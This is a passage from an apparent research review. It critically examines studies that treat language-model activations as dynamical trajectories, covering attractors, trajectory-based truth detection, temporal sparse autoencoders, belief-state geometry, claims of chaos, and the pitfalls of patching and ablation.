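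Di Sipio and colleagues also removed words from 50 sets of sentences. Removing "river" from "They went to the river bank yesterday" changed the trajectory of "bank" more than removing "yesterday" did. This is good evidence that context affects the trajectory, but any model that uses context would behave this way, with or without curvature. Removing "river" also moves "bank" to an earlier position in the sentence, while removing "yesterday" leaves its position unchanged.

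In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) reports an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in more than 25,000 chains of reasoning written by 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The result was similar in law, science, code and mathematics, and seems to be the opposite of a smooth path. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and feedforward layers push in opposite directions.

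The disagreement with the layer studies is mostly about what counts as a step. Anderson measured only the final layer and followed it from token to token, so the cosine of −0.4 does not measure how attention and feedforward layers affect each other within a pass. It is also close to what unordered data would give. If the states were independent draws from one distribution, the expected cosine would be −0.5, because a state far to one side would usually be followed by one nearer the middle. A correlation of just 0.2 between successive states would change the expected value to −0.4.

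### Clusters of prompts as attractors

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, use "attractor" in yet another sense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that prompts about the same fictional world have similar states at layer 24, even if they share almost no words. For example, the state for "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" is close to the state for "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" Programming languages cluster at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

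They explain the clusters as the result of a contraction, a map that brings all states closer together and so has exactly one fixed point. For each concept, they fit a single map of the form h' = Mh + t and apply it repeatedly to carry the states at layer 0 to the states at the chosen layer.

A good fit is weak evidence about what the layers in between do, because any tight cluster can be fitted well. Setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average gives a valid contraction that sends every prompt to the middle of the cluster in one step. The method also needs a separate map for each concept, whereas the model applies the same layers to prompts about Narnia and *Star Wars*. A nonlinear map can have several attractors, as the one-unit network does, but fitting one contraction per concept assumes that the model has them instead of testing whether it does. The states also leave their clusters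 as the remaining layers turn them into predictions.

In practice, Chytas and Singh compute an attractor as the average state of a concept's prompts at one layer. They used these static averages on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must stop answering questions about certain fictional authors, by blocking any answer whose state was too similar to a stored average. With the smallest set of authors, the overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.67 to 0.48, and the model's score on other questions stayed at 62.67. With the largest set, the overlap was 19.54, compared with 6.94 for a rival method that needs training and examples of what to keep. These results show that the clusters are well separated, but not whether the layers would pull a displaced state back into its cluster.

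### Can motion reveal whether an answer is right?

Trajectories might still be useful for prediction, whatever their shape means. *Truth as a Trajectory* tests this by giving a model a question and a candidate answer, then predicting from its activations whether the answer is correct. Simple measures such as speed, acceleration and curvature did not work consistently across datasets. Feeding an LSTM the displacement at every layer and token, d = h(l+1) − h(l), worked better. The subtraction is meant to remove information about the wording that stays stable across layers and leave the model's processing.

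The main baseline was a linear probe on the middle layer. Each classifier learned from one dataset and then faced eight others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM had the higher average for all eight training sets. Further comparisons on three of them help to identify the reason:

| Accuracy on unseen datasets (%) | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
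| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Displacements, in order (LSTM) | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Raw activations, in order (LSTM) | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

Order seems to matter, but the classifier that ignores order also has a different architecture, which could explain some of the difference. Displacement matters less than the theory suggests, because the same LSTM did as well or better with raw activations than with displacements on two of the three training sets. Much of the LSTM's advantage over the linear probe may come from reading every layer and token with 4.76 million parameters, while the probe reads one state with about 4,000.

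The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ scored only 85.1%. Leaving BoolQ out cuts the ARC-Challenge LSTM's lead over the probe from 8.8 points to 4.2.

In August 2026, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* repeated the comparison with a stronger probe, whose layer was chosen on validation data. An item counted as correct only if the right answer outscored every wrong one. After training on ARC-Challenge, the probe averaged 64.1% on unseen datasets and the displacement method 63.2%. On Story Cloze, where the original probe had scored 66.0%, the new one scored 91.3%. The displacement method still scored 3 to 13 points higher than the probe for the other five training sets.

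The August study's main argument is that knowing how a state moves, without knowing where it is, isn't enough to determine the computation. For example, the one-unit network h' = tanh(1.5h) has zero displacement at −0.86, 0 and 0.86, but the outer two states store opposite bits and the middle one stores none. A list of displacements loses only the starting state, because their sum gives how far and in which direction the state has moved. However, the LSTM would have to learn to add them.

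The study therefore adds two measures of location to displacement. One assigns the state at the end of the answer to one of 128 learned regions. The other records the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle and later layers. With ARC-Challenge as the training set, accuracy on unseen datasets rose to 75.2%. Across all six training sets, the combination beat displacement alone by 7 to 12 points and the probe by 10 to 21. It was also the best of the three methods on two Qwen models.

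Most of this gain comes from restoring static information. The main experiments add location to motion but never remove motion, so motion's own contribution is less clear. When a variant scored each reading separately, each one got some items right that the other two missed, so motion does seem to add some information.

The detector outperformed Llama's likelihoods on reasoning questions but not on news passages. After training on ARC-Challenge, it scored an average of 75.1% across eight reasoning datasets, against 55.1% for choosing the answer with the highest likelihood under Llama. On news passages in which a single fact had been altered, the detector picked the true version 58.2% of the time, against 72.3% for Llama's likelihoods.

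## Measuring language models token by token

Following a language model from token to token avoids one problem with following it from layer to layer, which is that each layer has different weights. The weights stay the same at every token step. Text generation is a feedback system. The model scores every possible next token, a decoding rule picks one, and that token becomes part of the next input.

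Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, which makes the loop deterministic. Sampling picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Two sampled runs from the same prompt can therefore diverge quickly by chance alone. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step and the rest is spread thinly over other tokens, the first ten tokens of the two runs will match only about 12% of the time.

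In Llama 3.1 8B, the store of earlier activations that attention uses grows by 65,536 numbers with every token. A recurrent network with 1,000 units has a state of 1,000 numbers however long the text is, so it has to overwrite old information.

A state that keeps growing never returns to an earlier value, so the loop strictly has no fixed points or cycles, even when a model gets stuck writing one word forever. Small disturbances also carry over differently than in a recurrent network, which passes its whole state to the next step at full numerical precision. In a transformer, the text and the weights determine the stored activations, and each step adds only one token from a fixed vocabulary to the text. A small change in the activations alters the text only if it changes which token is chosen.

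In many experiments the model only reads a supplied text. The loop is then open, meaning that the model's predictions do not affect its next input.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what the training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) implies about a sequence of tokens. For activations x₁, …, x_T, training minimizes

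Σ_t ( |x_t − D z_t|² + λR(z_t) ),

where D is the dictionary, z_t is the list of feature strengths at token t (its code), and R penalizes active features. Minimizing a sum is the same as maximizing the exponential of minus that sum, which is a product:

Π_t exp(−|x_t − D z_t|²) × Π_t exp(−λR(z_t)).

In Bayes's rule, the first product measures how well the codes account for the activations. The second is the prior, the probability of the codes before the data are observed. It has one separate factor per token, so it treats the codes at different tokens as independent. All the factors have the same form, so the expected number of active features is the same at the 5th token as at the 500th. The prior also assigns the same probability to a feature being active on two neighbouring tokens as on two tokens 400 apart.

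An SAE's codes can depart from its prior. If neighbouring activations are similar, their codes will often be similar. Some SAEs also fix only the average number of active features in a batch, so they can use more on later tokens if that reduces the error. The assumption causes more problems when few features can be active at once. Suppose activations lie on a circle, as those for the days of the week can, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. It has to divide the circle into arcs, so two almost identical activations on either side of a boundary share no feature. Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this for any limit on active features that does not exceed the number of directions in which the activations vary locally.

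They also measured how far real activations depart from the prior, using two pretrained models and text from the Pile, a large public collection. At each position they estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which activations differ between texts. It rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics do not change over time. The correlation between activations a given distance apart also depended on their position in the text. When they expressed each activation as a combination of the preceding ones, 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance.

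For comparison, 500 random directions in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Google's Gemma 2 2B, would account for 22% on average. Activations from an unrelated text would probably account for more, since all texts share some structure, but 80% is still hard to reconcile with independence.

### Separating the old from the new

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

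x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t.

The predictable code z_p comes from an attention layer that mixes the codes of earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel code z_n. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so the method assumes independence only for what is new at each token. The predictable part is what can be expressed of the current activation using earlier tokens. It is not strictly a forecast, because the attention layer uses the current activation to decide which earlier tokens to mix.

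When trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations from a billion tokens of text, the method explained about as much variance as the best ordinary SAE (79% for both on web text). The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. The predictable part would produce figures like these if it were a large vector that barely changed from token to token.

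The tests looked for structure that lasts longer than a word:

- **Stories.** In 50 synthetic stories with clear events, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. SAE codes showed little difference.
- **Misleading sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. The relation between the predictable codes of subject and verb was almost the same as in "The sailors man the boat", while SAE codes changed a lot.
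- **Conversations.** Predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a smooth path. On a measure of winding where lower is straighter, they scored about 2, and SAE codes scored 25 to 30.

These tests all favour slow signals. A plain moving average of the activations would also follow a smooth path, stay similar within an event, and make neighbouring phrases look alike in any sentence, misleading or not. The tests therefore show that the method isolates slow structure, but not that the model uses that structure in its computation.

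In a further test, the model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and a plot of the predictable codes reproduced the graph. The plot alone is weak evidence, because the last few nodes of a walk are always near the current one, so averaging them pulls each node towards its neighbours. Lubana and colleagues also intervened by replacing the final token's representation with that of another node. With the predictable codes, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine nodes. No other kind of code did so for any node.

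They report several limits of the method. During training, the novel part sometimes dominated and left the predictable part useless, often in Llama models, until they changed how the novel part selects its features. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that the assumptions behind ordinary SAEs may be right for such late layers, where the model discards context and selects a token. The independence of the novel parts from one another is also only an assumption.

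### Keeping the dictionary and adding smoothness

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make a smaller change. They reserve 20% of a 16,000-feature dictionary for content that should persist, such as the topic. These features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the other 80% fill in the rest. An extra loss term rewards persistence:

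−log [ exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j))) ].

Here z_t is the code for the persistent features, s is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. The numerator rewards similarity to the previous token of the same text, and the denominator penalizes similarity to tokens of other texts. Without that penalty, features that never changed would be ideal. With two texts in a batch, constant features give a loss of 0.69, while features that match perfectly within a text and are unrelated across texts give 0.31. The full loss adds a mirror-image term.

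On Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, probes predicted the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better from these codes than from those of standard SAEs. They predicted parts of speech about equally well from both. The codes would be expected to identify the question, because the loss trains the features to do nearly that. The subject labels are a fairer test, because different questions on the same subject never form a matching pair in training.

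Time affects which features this encoder learns, but once trained, it processes each activation separately, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis needs the context each time it is applied. Neither method describes how one state leads to the next. Favoring smoothness could also hide important short-lived signals. In the sentiment networks, "not" reversed the meaning of the next few words before its effect faded, and a loss that rewards persistence would push such a signal out of the persistent features.

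Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) do include a rule for how features change from token to token in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. In their model, each feature is a weighted sum of features at earlier tokens, other features at the same token, and noise. They prove that the data determine the features up to their order and scale if the relations between features are sparse and some further conditions hold. However, the rule is linear, so it could not let "not" reverse the effect of "bad".

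### Following a belief

These methods search for structure without saying in advance what it should look like. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start with a theory that predicts it. Suppose a hidden Markov model produces the text: it moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer who knows the rules but cannot see the hidden state keeps a probability for each one. If the row vector η holds these probabilities, a new token x changes them to

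η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule written as an update of a state, with tokens as inputs.

One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its hidden states are S0 (about to emit the 0), S1 (about to emit the 1) and SR (about to emit the random digit).

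| Digits seen | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ |

The first and last rows give the same prediction for the next digit, but only the observer in the last row knows what comes after that digit. A network that tracked only the next digit's probability would not need to distinguish the two.

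Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the ideal observer's beliefs. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered the same fractal from the network's 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the fractal collapsed to a point. In another process, every third bit depends on the two random bits before it, and many different beliefs imply the same next-bit probability. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). They had to combine activations from all the layers to find this match, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs.

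The tool is an ordinary linear probe, which is a static method. Its target, that fractal, comes from the theory of how beliefs move, and without the theory researchers would probably not have thought to probe for it.

### Beliefs in models that learned from ordinary text

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried the same with six openly available language models that had never trained on these processes. Each language model read 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F", from one of 40 hidden Markov models whose output the language models predict well. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the process and the language model. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed.

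A high R² can still overstate how well a model tracks hidden structure. The researchers also gave the models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, so there was little hidden structure to track. For three of the four families of processes, probes still recovered a surprising amount of what the full process's belief would have been. Activations hold plenty of information about recent letters, and a linear map can reconstruct much of a belief from it. In most cases the probes did better on the genuine sequences, and the difference was larger where the theory predicted a larger gap.

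Interventions add to the evidence. When the researchers overwrote the belief at the last ten positions, the model's next prediction shifted to what the new belief implied, and inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But the next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the shift could be explained by the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. The researchers also changed beliefs in a direction that leaves the probabilities unchanged. This change was detectable in later layers, but whether it affects predictions at later positions is unresolved.

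The most important gap for a dynamical account is that a transformer's beliefs may form a trajectory without one causing the next. A recurrent network has to compute its next belief from its last one, but a transformer can compute each belief afresh from all the earlier tokens. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) gives a possible example. In small transformers trained on the steps of a walker on a grid, the activations just after attention encode the walker's position divided by the number of steps. This is the average step so far, which attention can compute by weighting all earlier tokens equally. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but did not represent the position at a separate stage.

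Letters from an artificial process are also very different from English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added one of eight unrelated SAE directions to Gemma 2 2B's activations at each token while the model wrote ordinary text. The active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained only on the resulting text tracked the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognizing the current direction and only 0.08 from learning where it could move.

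Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, and the averages formed a ring in the right order. The ring was partly an artefact of averaging, because activations just after a change still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components. A weaker ring remained in other dimensions, and the true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives.

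In ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for clusters of features with the right shape, and only one cluster had support from both prediction and intervention.

### Is a chain of thought chaotic?

A different group of studies borrows general measures from physics and neuroscience. The best known is the Lyapunov exponent. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d(0) apart and are d(t) apart after t steps, it is

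λ = (1/t) ln( d(t) / d(0) ),

in the limit of a vanishingly small d(0) and then a large t. A distance that doubles every ten tokens gives λ ≈ 0.07. A positive exponent in a system that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. They used greedy decoding to exclude chance and compared runs with and without a tiny random vector added to the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. The runs separated abruptly once a token differed. Exponential curves fitted poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not obtain a robust overall exponent, but they still interpret the pattern as evidence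 of chaos.

It can arise without any exponential growth. The altered prompt stays in the model's store and slightly changes every later score. If one token in 200 is close enough to a tie for that change to decide it, the runs will separate after 200 tokens on average, with no build-up. While the tokens agree, the disturbance cannot compound from token to token as it would in a recurrent network, because every route from the prompt to a later token passes through each layer only once. The definition of the exponent requires disturbances so small that, barring exact ties, they would never change a token.

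Their own experiment, which limited how many tokens back the model could attend, fits this reading. With intermediate limits, the altered prompt fell out of range before any token had changed, and the runs never separated. In a chaotic system, the disturbance would have kept growing even without its source. The distribution of separation times would be a good further test. With a constant nudge, the chance of separating would be about the same at every token, whereas a growing disturbance would make that chance rise.

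The study still has a useful practical finding, which is that an imperceptible change to a prompt can eventually change a model's chain of reasoning. It measured when the texts diverge but didn't measure whether the answers were right.

### Borrowing from brain recordings

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded GPT-2 medium while it wrote 256 tokens. They combined two measures into one index. The first, the Hurst exponent, shows whether fluctuations persist over long stretches (above 0.5) or are uncorrelated (0.5), and the index rewards values near 0.7, which are typical of waking brains. The second, metastability, is how much the synchrony between activations varies over time. There were 15 runs in each of five conditions:

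| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Prompts that call for reasoning | 0.41 |
| The same, with noise in the top four layers' weights | 0.19 |
| The same, with attention heads removed from the top four layers | 0.17 |
| The same, with very random sampling | −0.19 |
| Prompts that ask for repetition | −0.58 |

After correction for multiple tests, ordinary reasoning differed significantly only from random sampling. The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. Its averages and standard errors imply a t-value of about 7.9 for the comparison between reasoning and repetition, but it reports 2.48.

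The damaged models show how feedback can confound such a measurement. The damage was in layers 20 to 23, above the recorded layers (1, 4, 7 and 10). Information doesn't flow to lower layers within a pass, so the damage could affect the recordings only by changing which tokens the model wrote. An intact model reading the same text would have had identical activations in the recorded layers. For these two conditions, then, the index measures a property of the text. Ugail and Howard recommend controls that match the randomness of the output, and say that a link between the index and task performance has yet to be established.

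In August 2026, Thornhill compared language models with brains more directly, by dividing changes in activity into a part driven by input and a part the system generates itself. For example, in a single unit with h' = 0.9h + x and independent random inputs, 81% of the next state's variance comes from the present state, but with h' = 0.1h + x only 1% does. After checking the method on synthetic systems, Thornhill applied it to recordings from cortex during decisions and to five language models building multi-step answers. Most of the change was self-generated in every cortical dataset but driven by input in all five models. In cortex, the self-generated part strengthened at the moment of commitment to a perceptual decision. The models had no attractor like the one in cortex and committed only at their output layer.

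The contrast depends on what counts as the system and what counts as its input. If a model's state is only the newest token's vector, everything attention retrieves from earlier tokens is input. If the state includes everything stored from earlier tokens as well, a model writing an answer receives no outside input after the prompt, and all of its dynamics are self-generated. Brain recordings have the opposite problem, because they miss most neurons and unrecorded input can be mistaken for memory, as in the earlier two-unit example. A fairer comparison would use only a small random sample of the language models' activations, so that most of the system is unobserved in both cases.

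## Experiments that push a network out of its usual states

To find which parts of a network cause an output, researchers patch components or remove them (ablation), because following the network's state does not show causes. But an intervention can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. The same weights can behave very differently in another operating regime, so the measured effect may come from the artificial state and not from the network's normal computation.

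### Two units that always agree

Suppose that two units hold the same value as each other on every input, either 1 or 3, and that the output is

y = h₁ + 5·ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 1).

In normal use, h₂ − h₁ is zero, so the ReLU outputs zero and the network's output equals h₁. A researcher wants to know what unit 1 contributes when both units have the value 3.

| Intervention | New state (h₁, h₂) | Output |
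|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Set unit 1 to zero | (0, 3) | 10 |
| Set unit 1 to its average | (2, 3) | 2 |
| Give unit 1 its value from the other kind of input | (1, 3) | 6 |
| Give both units their values from the other kind of input | (1, 1) | 1 |

Setting unit 1 to zero raises the output by switching on a ReLU that no real input switches on. The increase could be mistaken for evidence that the unit normally holds the output down. Setting the unit to its average also creates a state absent from the data, but it doesn't cause this problem because the ReLU stays off. Only the last intervention produces a state that occurs in use, but it cannot separate the effects of the two units.

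*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching has this problem in general. The measured effect of a component includes an interaction term that depends on the states of other components. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies which person in a sentence receives something, these interactions hide the effects of some components and exaggerate the effects of others.

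### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce a state outside the natural distribution, unless that distribution is a box aligned with the axes. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. They also found that three common methods moved states off the natural distribution: adding the difference between two class averages, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a subspace whose contents researchers can swap between inputs to change one variable, such as grammatical number.

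Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a network in which class A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and class B inputs activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes should turn a class B state into a class A one. For one of the two class B states, the answer changes to A, but only because unit 3 activates, which never happens on natural inputs, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would count this as a success.

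The same patch can have effects that appear only in other contexts. Adding a context signal of 0.8 to the network makes the patched state produce a third answer, C, which no natural input produces until the signal exceeds 1.25.

To keep patched states close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training. For each patched state, they average natural states that have the values the patch is meant to produce, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. On a synthetic task, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But the penalty applies to both harmless and harmful divergence, which Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell apart, and a smaller divergence can still activate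 a hidden pathway.

### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

To test possible ways to tell them apart, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so the prompts alone never activated it. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed back. They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, matching verbs to subjects and choosing "he" or "she".

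The distance between a patched state and the nearest natural states did not identify wrong-mechanism successes, those that depended on a planted pathway. AUROC measures the chance that a detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. On the pronoun task, two distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. A plausible reason is that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the genuine mechanism often requires a larger change.

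Testing the effects on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later MLP neurons within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models for pathways in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. Comparing whole combinations with natural ones helped in most of those cases, but no detector worked reliably for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

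Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially prone to this problem. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual downstream activity cut this share from at least 98.5% to less than 5%.

Planted pathways do not show how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching and DAS relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on the verb task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the answer. Their check detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes from visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those where each neuron stayed within its range. The low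 rate in unmodified models is therefore weak evidence about how often successes rely on unusual combinations of individually normal neuron activity.

### Zero, average or another input's value

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect the result of an ablation and that researchers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values on a common scale. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the claimed fact. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a' on its partner, let m be the midpoint and Δ = a' − a. Replacing the neuron's value with v then gives a dose of

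λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 12 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 11 for the true statement and −11 for the false one. Both statements then carry a "true" signal eleven times the normal size, so zeroing the neuron does not remove the signal. Replacing the value with the neuron's average over a balanced set is neutral on average, but the dose reached 5.1 in some of Ahmad and colleagues' pairs, because a small Δ magnifies any mismatch. Resampling takes the value from a random statement, so it is about equally likely to change almost nothing, if that statement is of the same kind, or to reverse the signal, if it is of the opposite kind.

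Patching and ablation can also disagree when both work as intended. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a decision can flip when any one component is patched but stay the same when any one is ablated. For example, suppose that two components each contribute −½ to a score, and a positive score means "yes". Removing either one leaves −½, so the answer is still "no". If each contributes +1 on a "yes" input, patching in either value gives +½ and changes the answer, so each component is sufficient to change the decision even though neither is necessary for it.

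### Self-repair

An ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because later components partly make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) showed this for whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have trained a model to compensate for damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect for single attention heads across ordinary text, though it was incomplete and noisy.

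Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can happen without anything switching on. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron receives that signal and subtracts half as much, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The later neuron seems to have compensated for the damage, although it follows the same rule as before.

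In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in these neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions changed. Of these contributions, 68 changed in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main signal, like the subtracting neuron. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two other doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then risen.

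The slope of each line is similar to an entry in a Jacobian. Only one kind of task supports this explanation, though the same pattern appeared in seven attention heads of the GPT-2 circuit. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not be typical. They also do not rule out backups that are inactive until damage occurs.

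Layers also correct one another when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, the vector a layer adds to the residual stream partly opposes the previous layer's vector, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to that contribution. For static methods, this means that a feature an SAE finds at one layer may be largely gone by the next.

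Patrawala and colleagues used Jacobians to see what the next layer removes. A layer adds its output to the state, so an eigenvalue of −1 cancels a disturbance and one of 0.5 enlarges it by half. Along the strongest directions of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near these two values. However, they averaged the Jacobian with its transpose, so these eigenvalues describe only what happens along a disturbance's own direction. If J = [[−1, 5], [−5, −1]], that average has two eigenvalues of −1, yet the disturbance (1, 0) becomes (0, −5), which is perpendicular to the original and five times as large.

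Correction can also happen over many tokens. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted off topic under steering, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. An experiment that measured only the next token would miss this recovery.

### Stable regions

Many small disturbances have little effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues gradually moved the state after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. With unrelated prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. In untrained models it changed steadily, and the jump became sharper with training and in larger models. Gemma models were an exception. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in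 GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE features are not surrounded by a similar region where the output barely changes. This was an early sign that activations can look realistic but behave differently from real ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the boundary is closer in meaningful directions. They rotated the state at an early layer towards a direction such as gender or wealth, and measured the angle at which the effect near the output passed a threshold. In six models, including a Gemma model, the state generally had to rotate further towards a mixture of two such directions than towards either one alone. Random directions did not show this pattern. The size of the difference depends on an exponent p, which is 2 if no direction is special and was about 2.3 for these directions. If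 both directions reach the threshold at the same angle, the sine of the angle for an equal mixture is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). With p = 2.3, the increase is only about 5%, so the difference is consistent but small.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares natural states with random ones that have the same mean and covariance. Natural states usually grew in length as they passed through a block of layers, while the random ones often shrank. At the best layers, the change in length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. After more layers, the random states grew at nearly the normal rate, which the researchers interpret as a return to the regions that natural states occupy.

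A normal growth rate does not prove that a state has returned, though. The "attracting basins" are also regions that the layers stretch less than their surroundings. If the layers multiplied distances by two inside a region and by five around it, the region would count as a basin even though its states moved farther apart.

The basins help with steering, whether or not they attract. Steering adds a vector to a model's state to change its behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the state landed at the bottom of the next basin. On text from a new source, the model produced Chinese tokens 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a tuned fixed strength and 82.4% for the best possible choice at each token.

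### Following the disturbance

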